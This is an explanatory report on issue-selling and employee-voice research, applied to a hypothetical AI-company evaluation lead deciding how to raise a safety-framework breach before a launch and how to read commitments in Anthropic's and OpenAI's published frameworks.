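# Raising safety concerns with leaders: issue selling, employee voice and framework obligations at AI companies

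## What issue selling and employee voice are, and what a safety framework obliges

Issue selling is the effort by people below the top of an organisation to draw leaders' attention to an issue and shape how leaders understand it. Employee voice means voluntarily telling someone with the authority to act about concerns, problems or suggestions. Research on voice goes back to 1970 and research on issue selling to the early 1990s. Nearly all of this research comes from ordinary workplaces such as factories, hospitals and offices. Both ideas are now relevant to a newer problem, in which an employee at an AI company believes the company is about to depart from its published safety rules.

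In a hypothetical case, an evaluation lead at an AI company runs pre-release tests of a new model's capabilities. One set of results shows that the model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework, the published document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards or decisions must follow. The framework requires a particular safeguard before the company releases any model above that threshold to customers. Launch is 18 days away, and the engineers have not finished building the safeguard.

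Nobody in this story is hiding anything, since the results are in a shared folder and the delay is recorded on an engineering tracker. But the people who could reschedule the launch may have seen neither, or may have seen both without connecting them.

### How an issue reaches leaders

Senior managers can attend to only a few of the issues that compete for their time, so merit alone does not ensure that an issue reaches them. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford began with this premise in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), the paper that founded research on issue selling. They studied the individuals who promote an issue, whereas earlier work had studied how an organisation detects changes in its surroundings and turns them into strategy. *The Construction of A Strategic Issue* (Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, 2024) describes their account as one in which a "seller" without decision-making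 power packages an issue and then sells it to a "target" who has that power.

Packaging means choosing how to describe the issue. *Issue selling* (Yakis-Douglas, 2025) gives the example of tying a new issue to one that has already won resources. Selling means choosing whom to tell, through which channel and with which allies. The evaluation lead could present the missing safeguard as an engineering delay, a breach of a public commitment or a danger to people outside the company. The facts would be the same, but the issue would probably be discussed in a different meeting each time.

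Dutton and Ashford offered a theory of issue selling, with propositions for others to test. Vacquier and colleagues think it is too simple because it assumes a lone seller who already knows what the issue is and why it matters. The 42 middle managers they interviewed first tried out fragments of the story in informal talk with colleagues they were close to, and only later assembled the fragments into an account fit for a formal setting such as a management committee. On this view, the evaluation lead does not yet have a finished issue to sell. Conversations with the engineer who owns the safeguard, or with whoever drafted the relevant clause, will change what the lead thinks the problem is. The lead has only 18 days for this process, which can take weeks, months or occasionally years.

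Yakis-Douglas notes that this research bases both its theory and its measure of success on leaders' attention. By that measure, the lead succeeds once the chief executive puts the safeguard on an agenda, even if the model still launches on the original date.

### Speaking up and staying silent

The study of voice began with customers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. He defined voice very broadly, from "faint grumbling to violent protest", and other scholars soon applied the idea to employees.

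*Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) traces two literatures back to Hirschman, and scholars in each rarely read the other. Industrial relations scholars kept his emphasis on grievance. They study unions, works councils and complaint procedures, and they assume that workers and managers want different things. Organisational behaviour scholars, following an influential 1998 paper by Linn Van Dyne and Jeffrey LePine, study individuals who make constructive suggestions to their bosses, and they assume that both sides mostly want the organisation to do well. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that in this second literature Hirschman's objectionable state of affairs has largely disappeared, and silence has replaced exit as the alternative to voice.

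Most of the experiments and surveys that could guide the evaluation lead come from organisational behaviour, so its definitions need some care. Morrison's review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), which brought scattered studies together into one body of research, defines voice as informal, discretionary communication directed upward to someone who could act, and intended to bring improvement. Silence means withholding such input, so it requires having something to say, as when an engineer knows the safeguard will be late but doesn't mention it at the launch meeting.

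Because voice is discretionary, only some of what the evaluation lead does in the invented case qualifies. Reporting test scores is part of the lead's job and hardly counts as voice. Voice begins when the lead goes beyond the report and tells someone that the scores are incompatible with the launch date. A company can therefore have complete and honest evaluation reports while nobody raises that conflict.

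Researchers also distinguish promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or failure. The lead's message is prohibitive. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) treats both as constructive in intent. It also cites a caution from Jian Liang and colleagues, who drew the distinction in 2012, that a warning may be riskier to give because the listener may become defensive and miss the good intention behind it. Morrison's review adds that prohibitive voice depends more than promotive voice on psychological safety, the shared belief that colleagues and superiors will not punish or humiliate a person for speaking up or admitting error. Futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing, is a separate obstacle that can exist even when an employee feels safe.

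Individual choices only partly explain why whole organisations go quiet. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) treats silence as a collective condition that originates in management. Top managers fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, and many hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way centralise decisions and seldom ask for criticism. Employees talk to each other and conclude, sometimes on little evidence, that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, a dissenter fails to get an expected promotion, the story spreads, and people soon believe that the company punishes dissent, whatever the real reason for the decision.

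The most useful part of this argument for the launch case is that top managers may not realise they lack information, and may read silence as consensus. A chief executive who hears no objection in a launch review has learned little about whether anyone objects. However, the 2000 paper is a theoretical model, and the figures in the short version are only suggestive. In the authors' interviews with working MBA students, 85 percent had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. This shows that the experience is common, but not how often the concern was serious or correct.

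By the time of Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, the literature had grown roughly tenfold, and a search of only top-tier journals from 2014 to 2021 found 158 papers. Elad Sherf and colleagues showed in 2021 that silence is more than the absence of voice, contrary to how the field had long treated it. How much people speak up depends mainly on whether they expect to have an impact, while how much they withhold depends mainly on whether they feel safe. Someone can therefore speak up often and still withhold a concern that leaders need to hear.

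According to the same review, the standard questionnaires have no items on raising misconduct, harassment or fraud, which is probably the biggest gap for this report's purposes. Researchers had equated helping others with helping the organisation, so they learned a lot about suggestions for better procedures and rather little about telling a company that it is doing wrong. Raising a framework breach falls somewhere between the two. The breach may involve no misconduct, only a late safeguard and a fixed date, but the person who raises it is telling leaders that they are about to break a commitment.

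Researchers who study issue selling look at whether an issue gets leaders' attention, while those who study voice look at whether a person speaks up and, more recently, how the manager reacts. *When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015) even places issue selling outside voice, on the ground that it is not driven by an explicit desire for change. That is hard to accept in the case of the evaluation lead, who wants leaders' attention in order to change the launch. For such a person, the two literatures describe the same activity, and each covers what the other leaves out.

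Three more terms describe what may follow a first attempt to raise a concern. Escalation means taking the concern to a higher or more formal authority after the first recipient has not resolved it. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to correct it, through a formal internal channel or outside the organisation. Retaliation means adverse treatment of a person for raising a concern. Bashshur and Oc count whistleblowing as a form of voice, but Morrison's 2023 review excludes external whistleblowing, so a finding about "voice" may not apply to a report to a regulator.

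### What a framework obligation contains

A framework obligation is something the framework says the company will do when a stated condition is met. Safety frameworks also contain aspirations, descriptions of current practice and research plans, none of which obliges anyone to act by a given date. People can disagree about each part of an obligation, including the condition and the required action.

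| Part of the obligation | In the launch example | What people may dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model scores above the threshold | Whether the test was sound, and whether the result holds for the version that will launch |
| Required action | A particular safeguard is working before release | What "working" means, and whether a limited release counts as a release |
| Decision-maker | Whoever rules that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguard suffices | Whether the lead's finding settles the question or only informs it |
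| Room for discretion | Wording that allows a substitute safeguard, an exception or an amendment | Whether leaders are using that wording openly and by the stated procedure |

The last row covers escape clauses, wording that lets the company depart from an obligation, for instance by judgement, exception or amendment. A company may include such wording in good faith, because nobody can foresee every case when drafting a threshold, and a rule without exceptions might hold back a harmless model because of a faulty test. But an escape clause changes what the lead can truthfully say. If the framework lets the chief executive accept an equivalent safeguard, the fact that the required one is unfinished does not yet mean the company is breaking its framework.

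The lead may therefore have two concerns and should know which one they are raising. The first is about compliance, that the company is not doing something it said it would do. The second is about danger, that the model could help someone cause harm. The two usually occur together, but answering one does not answer the other. Leaders might use an escape clause exactly as written, which would keep the company in compliance but leave the model as dangerous as before. Or the company might miss a procedural step on a model that poses little risk.

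A written obligation also changes the seller's position. In Dutton and Ashford's setting, the seller has to persuade leaders that an issue deserves their attention. Under a written obligation, the company has already said publicly that it does, before knowing which model or launch date would be at stake. The lead can ask leaders to apply an existing decision instead of making a new one. This should be an advantage, although none of the studies discussed so far tested it.

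### How researchers know what they know

Much of the evidence on issue selling comes from asking managers to recall an occasion when they pushed an issue, then looking for patterns across their accounts. Unlike most other methods, this covers the whole process from first worry to final decision, but memory and selection distort the evidence. Vacquier and colleagues knew each outcome in advance and interviewed only the sellers, so even the target's reaction is known only from the seller's account. Of the 14 managers in their sample from agri-food and car companies, 13 described a success. The success most similar to the evaluation lead's problem was a warning about a serious fault in a braking system. With so few failures for comparison, nobody can tell whether the tactics in the successful cases caused the success, because managers whose warnings went nowhere may have used the same tactics.

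Surveys reach far more people and can show which conditions go along with speaking up. They provide weaker evidence about causes, and their results depend on who fills them in. Bashshur and Oc report results from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Voice correlated at 0.59 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with job performance as rated by peers, supervisors and the employees themselves. With objective measures such as productivity, the correlation was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. Surveys seem to capture, in part, how people who speak up look to others and to themselves.

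Experiments test cause directly. In a typical scenario experiment, participants read about an employee who raises a concern, with one detail varied at random, and then say how they would respond. Any difference between the groups comes from that detail. But participants have nothing at stake, so they may not react as an executive would with a launch date, a budget and a competitor to think about. Some researchers combine methods for this reason. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. According to NYU Stern's summary, all three studies showed that feeling powerless plays a key part in silence. Their agreement makes this finding more trustworthy than if it came from only one of them.

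Fieldwork, in which a researcher watches an organisation over months or works from records made at the time, comes closest to showing what actually happens. It can show who said what before the outcome was known, and whether anything changed afterwards. Vacquier and colleagues credit a 2007 study by Jennifer Howard-Grenville with showing that issue sellers learn and adjust as they go, which a one-off questionnaire would miss. The drawback is that a single organisation may not be typical.

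All of these methods share a weakness, which is that many studies, especially experiments, measure endorsement rather than change. Endorsement is a manager's judgement that a concern has merit and should go further, though Nieberle and Fladerer complain that researchers use the word for quite different responses. A manager who tells the evaluation lead "good catch, let's look into it" has endorsed the concern but brought the safeguard no nearer completion. Bashshur and Oc write that most definitions of voice include the wish to change something, yet researchers across the field seldom test whether change occurred. They distinguish between having an opportunity to speak, speaking, being ignored, being acknowledged and seeing change enacted. These differences matter because people can value being heard even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment they cite, people who could give their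 opinion only after the decision had been made still rated the process as fairer than did people who had no say. A company could likewise run a well-liked process for hearing safety concerns without changing any launch.

Few studies of either issue selling or voice cover AI companies, so applying them there takes judgement. Leaders' attention is surely scarce in AI companies too, and there is no obvious reason why executives there would welcome bad news more than others do. But the effects may differ in size. A researcher whom several rival laboratories would hire has an exit that most hospital nurses lack. Researchers in organisational behaviour have studied silence rather than exit as the alternative to voice, so their work offers little evidence on how the option of leaving changes what people dare to say. The technical facts are also less settled than in the case of a faulty brake. Two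 competent people can disagree about whether an evaluation shows that the model has crossed the threshold, and a leader who hesitates may be evading the obligation or may doubt the test.

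## Deciding whether to speak: why people stay silent about risks

For now, the executives who set the launch date will learn that it conflicts with the framework only if the evaluation lead decides to tell them.

Many people who see a risk say nothing, and the remedy depends on why. Someone who fears punishment needs protection, whereas someone who thinks a warning would be pointless needs to find a person who can act on it. Someone who assumes that a colleague has already spoken up may only need to check.

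### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. The interviews covered specific occasions when the employees had felt unable to speak openly to a superior. About half said they were generally comfortable raising problems at work, and 23 percent said they were not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. Most of that group could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. The evaluation lead may likewise find it easier to discuss test scores from their own project than a launch date that falls outside it.

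People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent). Problems with how the organisation worked came next (35 percent), followed by company policies or decisions they disagreed with (22.5 percent) and ethical or fairness issues (20 percent). A missing safeguard can involve all four, for example when an engineer is behind schedule, no process connected the test results to the launch, the lead disagrees with the launch date, and the company may break a public promise.

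The interviewees gave five main fears and beliefs as reasons for staying silent. Most gave more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The last column illustrates each reason with an invented version from the launch example.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | What the evaluation lead might think |
|---|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% | "I'll be the person who always wants to delay things." |
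| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | "The engineers will stop telling me when they're behind." |
| Futility | 25% | "They've already promised customers the date." |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | "This will come up in my performance review." |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | "The person building the safeguard will get the blame." |

Fear of losing a job or a promotion ranked only fourth. Milliken and colleagues suggest, in what they call speculative theory building, why being labelled a troublemaker might worry people more. Colleagues trust a person with that label less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less readily. The person then does the job less well, and their career suffers without anyone having decided to punish them. An evaluation lead would be exposed to this, because the job depends on other teams giving early access to models and honest accounts of their progress.

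Some interviewees had learned to stay silent from their own experience, and others from watching colleagues. One man received unkind emails after offering ideas at a meeting. One woman stayed quiet about an issue because her boss had told someone else who raised it, "you got what you deserved." A belief based on a story like this is worth re-examining. The lead can ask who spoke, what about and to whom, and whether the launch concern resembles it.

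The sample was small and fairly young, and people were recalling past events. The questions also focused on silence, so there is no comparison with times when the same people did speak. They may have feared being labelled just as much on those occasions. The percentages show which reasons people readily give, but they are weak evidence of how strongly each reason affects behaviour.

Some of the reluctance to speak up comes from a general unwillingness to pass on bad news, to bosses or anyone else, because delivering it is uncomfortable. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described this "mum effect" in 1970. Hierarchy seems to make it worse. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. The evidence that people do this most when they want promotion or distrust their supervisor is less consistent.

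The mum effect is easy to miss in oneself because people often soften the message instead of staying silent. A lead who writes "we're tracking a dependency on the safeguard work" may sincerely believe they have raised the concern. The lead can check by rereading the message and asking whether a busy executive would learn from it that the launch date conflicts with the framework.

### Rules that people follow without testing them

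People who stayed silent may not know why, so asking them may not reveal the reason. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and so rarely examine. They interviewed more than 230 employees at every level of a multinational high-tech company about times when they had and had not spoken up, as Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. They then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and developed questionnaires for five of these beliefs in two further studies. Scores on the questionnaires helped to predict silence even after accounting for already known causes.

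Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* reproduces sample statements for the five beliefs. In paraphrase, they are:

- Whoever helped to create a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a clear solution.
- Raising a problem in front of people senior to the boss makes the boss look bad.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of the group by speaking up without warning.
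- Going along quietly does more for a career than pointing out what could be better.

Each of these is sometimes true, but people go wrong when they apply them without checking. Detert, writing for the World Economic Forum (2022), says that such beliefs lead people to censor themselves where it might be safe to speak. People can do this without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." The evaluation lead could feel calm throughout a launch review, with only a vague sense that this isn't the right meeting to raise a concern.

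People can often state their rules for staying quiet if someone asks. *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, a 2025 column by Detert in MIT Sloan Management Review, starts from the premise that most employees know what they cannot say. But according to Knoll, Neves and colleagues in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, they miss how these rules affect their own behaviour. One way to notice this effect is to write down the reason for staying quiet as a general rule, such as "evaluators report scores and product managers decide about launches". The lead can then try to remember who set the rule, whether anyone has broken it, and what happened.

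Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to hold similar rules about speaking up. These shared rules helped explain employees' motives for silence, even after accounting for how open the manager and the organisation seemed. Detert and Edmondson had traced the rules mainly to early experience with parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll and colleagues argue that people also learn them at work and that the rules can therefore change, although their study did not track anyone's beliefs over time.

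The evidence is weaker where researchers measured speaking instead of silence. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* tested the rules against supervisors' ratings of how much 1,032 employees of an investment firm spoke up. Only the rule about embarrassing the boss in public predicted those ratings on its own. The rules may matter less than Detert and Edmondson thought, but supervisors' ratings are a poor record of what people hold back, because supervisors hear only what people tell them.

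Fear may also be more basic than any belief. *Silenced by Fear* (2009), a theoretical paper by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, Detert, Linda Treviño and Edmondson, argues that people have evolved to learn certain fears quickly and lose them slowly. In Agility Visual's account of the argument, fear of authority is one of these, like fear of snakes and heights, because angering a powerful member of one's group could once lead to ostracism or death. Speaking up to a boss still feels like a challenge to authority, so it can set off the same fear even when the worst likely outcome is an awkward meeting.

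The evolutionary explanation relies on indirect evidence, such as studies of modern tribal societies, and would be hard to test. The lead can use the paper without accepting that explanation, because the claim that fear can be out of proportion to the danger does not depend on where the fear came from. Milliken and colleagues reach a similar view, citing research showing that frightened people more easily recall things that match their fear and so may overestimate the chance of a bad outcome.

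A sign of this kind of fear is feeling dread before having any particular consequence in mind. The lead can try to turn the dread into a prediction by asking who would do what, and when that last happened to someone with a similar concern. If there is a specific answer, the fear is informative, because some people who raise concerns do lose promotions or jobs. If there is no answer, the feeling is a poor guide to the risk.

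### Telling fear from futility

Some people stay quiet because they expect punishment and others because they expect to be ignored, but an observer can't tell the two apart from their silence alone. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), which pooled results from 162 papers, provides the main evidence for treating them separately. The correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, whereas exact opposites would have a correlation of −1.

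The belief that speaking would have an impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice that the predictors explained, and psychological safety accounted for 28 percent. For silence, safety accounted for 85 percent and impact for 11 percent. These are shares of the explained variation, not of all the differences between people. The data on silence also came from fewer respondents, about 12,500 compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

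In a second study, Sherf and colleagues surveyed employees repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern. How much people had spoken up or withheld did not predict their later beliefs about whether speaking up would have an impact or be safe. This makes it less likely that people first stay silent and then adopt a belief to justify their silence.

The low correlation describes behaviour across many issues. A person either raises a particular concern or doesn't, so fear and futility both make the evaluation lead less likely to speak. The lead's wider habits may still show which is stronger. If the lead often suggests better tests but never mentions a launch date, fear is the more likely explanation, because someone who thought all input was pointless would probably have stopped suggesting tests too.

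The lead can imagine two situations to separate fear from futility more directly. In the first, raising the concern could have no personal consequences for the lead. If it still seems hardly worth the trouble, the obstacle is futility. In the second, the executive would certainly postpone the launch but would be furious. If the lead still hesitates, the obstacle is fear, or possibly doubt about whether the concern is correct.

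*Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Marisa Rosen's review column for practitioners, cites a 2022 meta-analysis as evidence that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. This is compatible with the claim by Sherf and colleagues, which is about differences between people rather than how common each reason is. If nearly everyone in a company doubts that leaders will act, futility will be a very common reason for silence, but it will do little to explain why some people withhold more than others.

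UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* reports that managers often avoid asking for input because they lack the authority to act on it. The lead may therefore be right that telling the immediate boss would achieve nothing, but wrong to conclude that telling anyone else at the company would be futile too.

### When everyone already knows

People may stay silent even when they feel safe speaking up and believe leaders would act. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that when several people know about a problem, each feels less responsible for reporting it. The name comes from the bystander effect in emergencies, where someone whose car breaks down on a busy road may get no help because every driver expects another to stop.

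Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes three studies. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they regarded as open secrets. The researchers found the same effect in two experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults, which they ran because widely known problems might simply be older ones that people have got used to. In all three studies, the effect persisted after controlling for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference.

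Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when a person's peers have good relationships with managers, and they report evidence for this. It makes sense, because a colleague who talks easily with the head of product could pass the message on. Approachable leaders might therefore unintentionally make each employee feel less needed as a messenger.

In the launch example, the people who read the shared folder think everyone knows the test results, and the people who follow the engineering tracker think everyone knows about the delay. Each group may assume that leaders have the full picture. But only someone who has seen both the folder and the tracker could have given leaders that picture, and the lead may be one of very few people who have.

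A sign of this cause is the thought "they must know". The lead can check it by finding out who told which decision-maker, and when. If nobody can name the person who did, it is safest to assume that nobody has. Asking takes one message and carries little risk, so this is probably the easiest cause of silence to remove. However, in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had held something back said colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it, which suggests that shared knowledge and shared unease often go together.

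### Putting numbers on the decision

According to *Employee Voice and Silence*, researchers had come to see the choice as depending on two judgements, whether speaking will change anything and whether it is safe. They can be combined in a simple sum:

Value of speaking = (chance of action × value of action) − (chance of a personal cost × size of that cost)

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, the lead values finishing the safeguard before launch at 100 and rates the personal harm from a bad reaction at 30. The lead thinks there is a 10 percent chance that leaders will act and a 20 percent chance of a bad reaction. The expected value of speaking is then (0.10 × 100) − (0.20 × 30) = +4. The table shows how this value changes when only the probabilities change.

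| The lead's view | Chance of action | Chance of personal cost | Value of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 20% | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Leaders are half as likely to act | 5% | 20% | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Retaliation is twice as likely | 10% | 40% | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Leaders are half as likely to act, but so is retaliation | 5% | 10% | 5 − 3 = +2 |

In the second row, the lead is no more afraid than before but now stays silent instead of speaking. A company's promise not to punish anyone would not address the main reason for that silence. The promise could still lead them to speak, as the last row shows, because in this calculation a lower risk makes up for a lower chance of success. Sherf and colleagues' results suggest that people do not trade the two off so neatly.

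The second row also describes the bystander effect. If the lead believes there is a 50% chance that a colleague will get leaders to act anyway, speaking adds only five percentage points to the chance of action, and the result is −1. Five colleagues could each reason this way and all stay silent, each relying on the other four.

The sum gives silence a value of 0, which is doubtful because keeping quiet may itself cause worry and regret. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less voice. Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was linked far more closely to silence than to a lack of voice. The correlation doesn't prove that silence wears people down, since exhausted people may stop raising things. But if worry and regret took even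 2 points off the value of keeping quiet for the lead, silence would be worth −2, and speaking would be the better choice at −1.

The result also depends on whose benefit the lead counts. The loss of 30 falls on the lead, while most of the 100 goes to people outside the company. Someone who counted only personal gains would get an answer close to −6, apart from any credit for having spoken. Someone who counted harm to outsiders in full might think 100 far too low. If preventing the harm is worth 1,000, the value of speaking returns to +4 even with only a 1 percent chance of action. But a large enough invented number can justify any alarm, including a false one that delays a harmless product. Trying a range of plausible values to see whether the answer changes is safer than trusting any one result.

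This calculation cannot account for duty. The company gave the lead the job of finding out whether models cross the threshold, and told the public that it would act on the answer. People outside the company cannot see the shared folder, so they depend on someone inside to connect the result with the promise. On this view, the lead owes the decision-makers a plain statement of the conflict however the calculation comes out, and the calculation is useful mainly for deciding how to make the statement and how far to go if it fails. But a sense of duty is not always enough to make people speak. One man whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed felt "a moral imperative to act" on behalf of a co-worker, yet did nothing, expecting to be fired or fall out of favour if he acted.

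Finally, the probabilities are guesses, and the lead can improve them by asking someone close to the launch decision a short question, such as whether the executives have seen the latest test results. Asking risks very little, and the answer may show that the chance of action is much higher or lower than 10 percent.

### Whether to wait for solid data

Of the rules that Detert and Edmondson identified, the one about solid data sounds most like good advice, and it has some merit. Rosen reports that people who share low-quality ideas lose standing with peers and supervisors and often come to seem incompetent. If the lead raises an alarm and the test turns out to be faulty, people will probably take the next warning less seriously.

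However, managers do not always demand firsthand evidence. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed more than two million reports that employees of publicly traded US companies made through internal reporting systems. Managers were more likely to find a report credible and act on it when the employee had heard about the problem from others than when they had experienced it directly. Secondhand evidence is not necessarily weak, and employees may report only the more convincing things they hear, so the finding doesn't show that managers will act on a hunch. But it is a reason against staying quiet merely because somebody else saw the problem.

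The lead may also have more solid data than it seems, because the framework, the test results and the tracker already document the compliance concern. The lead cannot prove that the model would help someone cause serious harm, and proof might come only after release, when someone has used the model to do it. But a company that ties safeguards to test results has chosen to act before such proof exists. If the lead waited for proof before speaking, they would be holding the warning to a stricter standard than the framework sets for the safeguard.

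Some evidence is worth waiting for, provided it can arrive while leaders can still use it. Suppose the launch is 18 days away, and the engineers could finish the safeguard in 12 days if leaders assigned more people to it. Leaders then have to hear about the problem within six days to keep both the safeguard and the launch date. That leaves time to repeat the test, which takes four days and might prevent a false alarm, but not for a three-week outside review, however much better its evidence would be. Later warnings can still work, but they require delaying the launch, which is harder for leaders to accept. Rosen cites research suggesting that managers can make more use of input when it comes earlier in a project.

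The amount of evidence the lead needs also depends on what they want to say. They need a strong case to argue for cancelling a launch, but they can tell the person in charge that one test run crossed the threshold and that a repeat will finish on Thursday, as long as both statements are true. This tells leaders that the result is still uncertain and gives them four days to prepare that they would otherwise lose.

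Waiting until one has a solution is harder to defend. The lead doesn't control the engineers' time or the launch calendar, so the people best placed to find a solution may not have heard about the problem yet. Lack of confidence is also a weak reason to wait. Edmondson points out in HR Magazine that confidence doesn't always match the quality of what someone knows, and that people may hold back something valuable because they feel unsure of it. If the lead does decide to wait, it helps to write down beforehand which result would settle the matter and the date on which they will raise the concern regardless, since otherwise each test can become a reason to wait for another.

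## Turning a framework clause into a specific request

If the evaluation lead tells an executive that the launch "seems unsafe", the executive can agree and still change nothing. It is better to ask for something the executive has to grant, refuse or postpone to a stated date, and to get the answer in writing. A safety framework makes this easier because the company has already written down part of the request.

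### Finding the clause that is in force

Companies revise their frameworks often, so it is easy to quote a rule that no longer exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions in less than five months, from 3.0 on 24 February to 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) posts marked-up comparisons for several versions on its policy page, and these are the quickest way to see whether a clause has changed.

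The February rewrite removed the clause an employee would probably most want to quote. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this to the first version, in which Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

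Whether or not that argument is right, Anthropic has withdrawn the old promise. If an employee cites it, a leader could point this out and end the conversation without discussing the model at all. So the lead should copy out the exact clause, with its version number and effective date, before writing anything else.

### Separating "will" from "may"

The next step is to look at the verbs. "Will" and "will not" usually create obligations, whereas "may", "aim to", "expect to" and "strive to" usually don't. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report, which sets out its models' dangers and whether the benefits justify them, every three to six months. The last one came out in August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027, and anyone can tell whether it is late. By contrast, Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models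 safer, so leaders who considered a pause and rejected it would have done what they said.

Some clauses commit the company to a specific action but let it judge when the condition for acting has been met. Anthropic will publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, even if the model met the condition earlier. An employee who thinks a model already qualifies should therefore ask whether anyone has made the determination and, if not, who will make it and when. Complaining about a missed deadline would be a mistake, because the 30 days may not have started.

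OpenAI announced its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Somebody still has to judge how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism of the text is fair, but employees can still ask how OpenAI applied it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI bases its approval decisions on reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An employee can ask to see those reports.

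OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The original requirement applies until someone uses the clause, and it probably still applies if nobody can say which rival system justified the change or who approved it. Any conditions attached to the clause are worth checking one by one.

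Anthropic's escape clause instead ends a promise to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An employee could ask whether leaders currently believe Anthropic has such a lead, and when they last checked.

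| What the company has written | Kind of wording | What an employee can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Firm | The publication date and the person responsible for meeting it |
| Anthropic will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust, though "specifics may change" | Firm about strength, open about method | A comparison showing that a replacement is as strong as the original |
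| Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | Discretionary | Written reasons for not pausing, and the date on which leaders considered it |
| OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Left to judgement | The safeguards report, and a statement of how much risk the approver accepted |
| OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements because of a rival | Escape clause | A recorded exception naming the rival system, the changed requirement and the approver |

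Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework Critical Capability Levels. An employee there can read the clauses attached to each level in the same way.

### From the condition to the decision

Once the lead has the right clause, they need to show that its condition has been met, which can depend on a single word. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company can meet it if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Because of the word "expect", the doubling need not have happened yet.

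On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met this threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and assessed that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An employee who argued only from the newest model's scores would have missed the part of the condition that Anthropic relied on.

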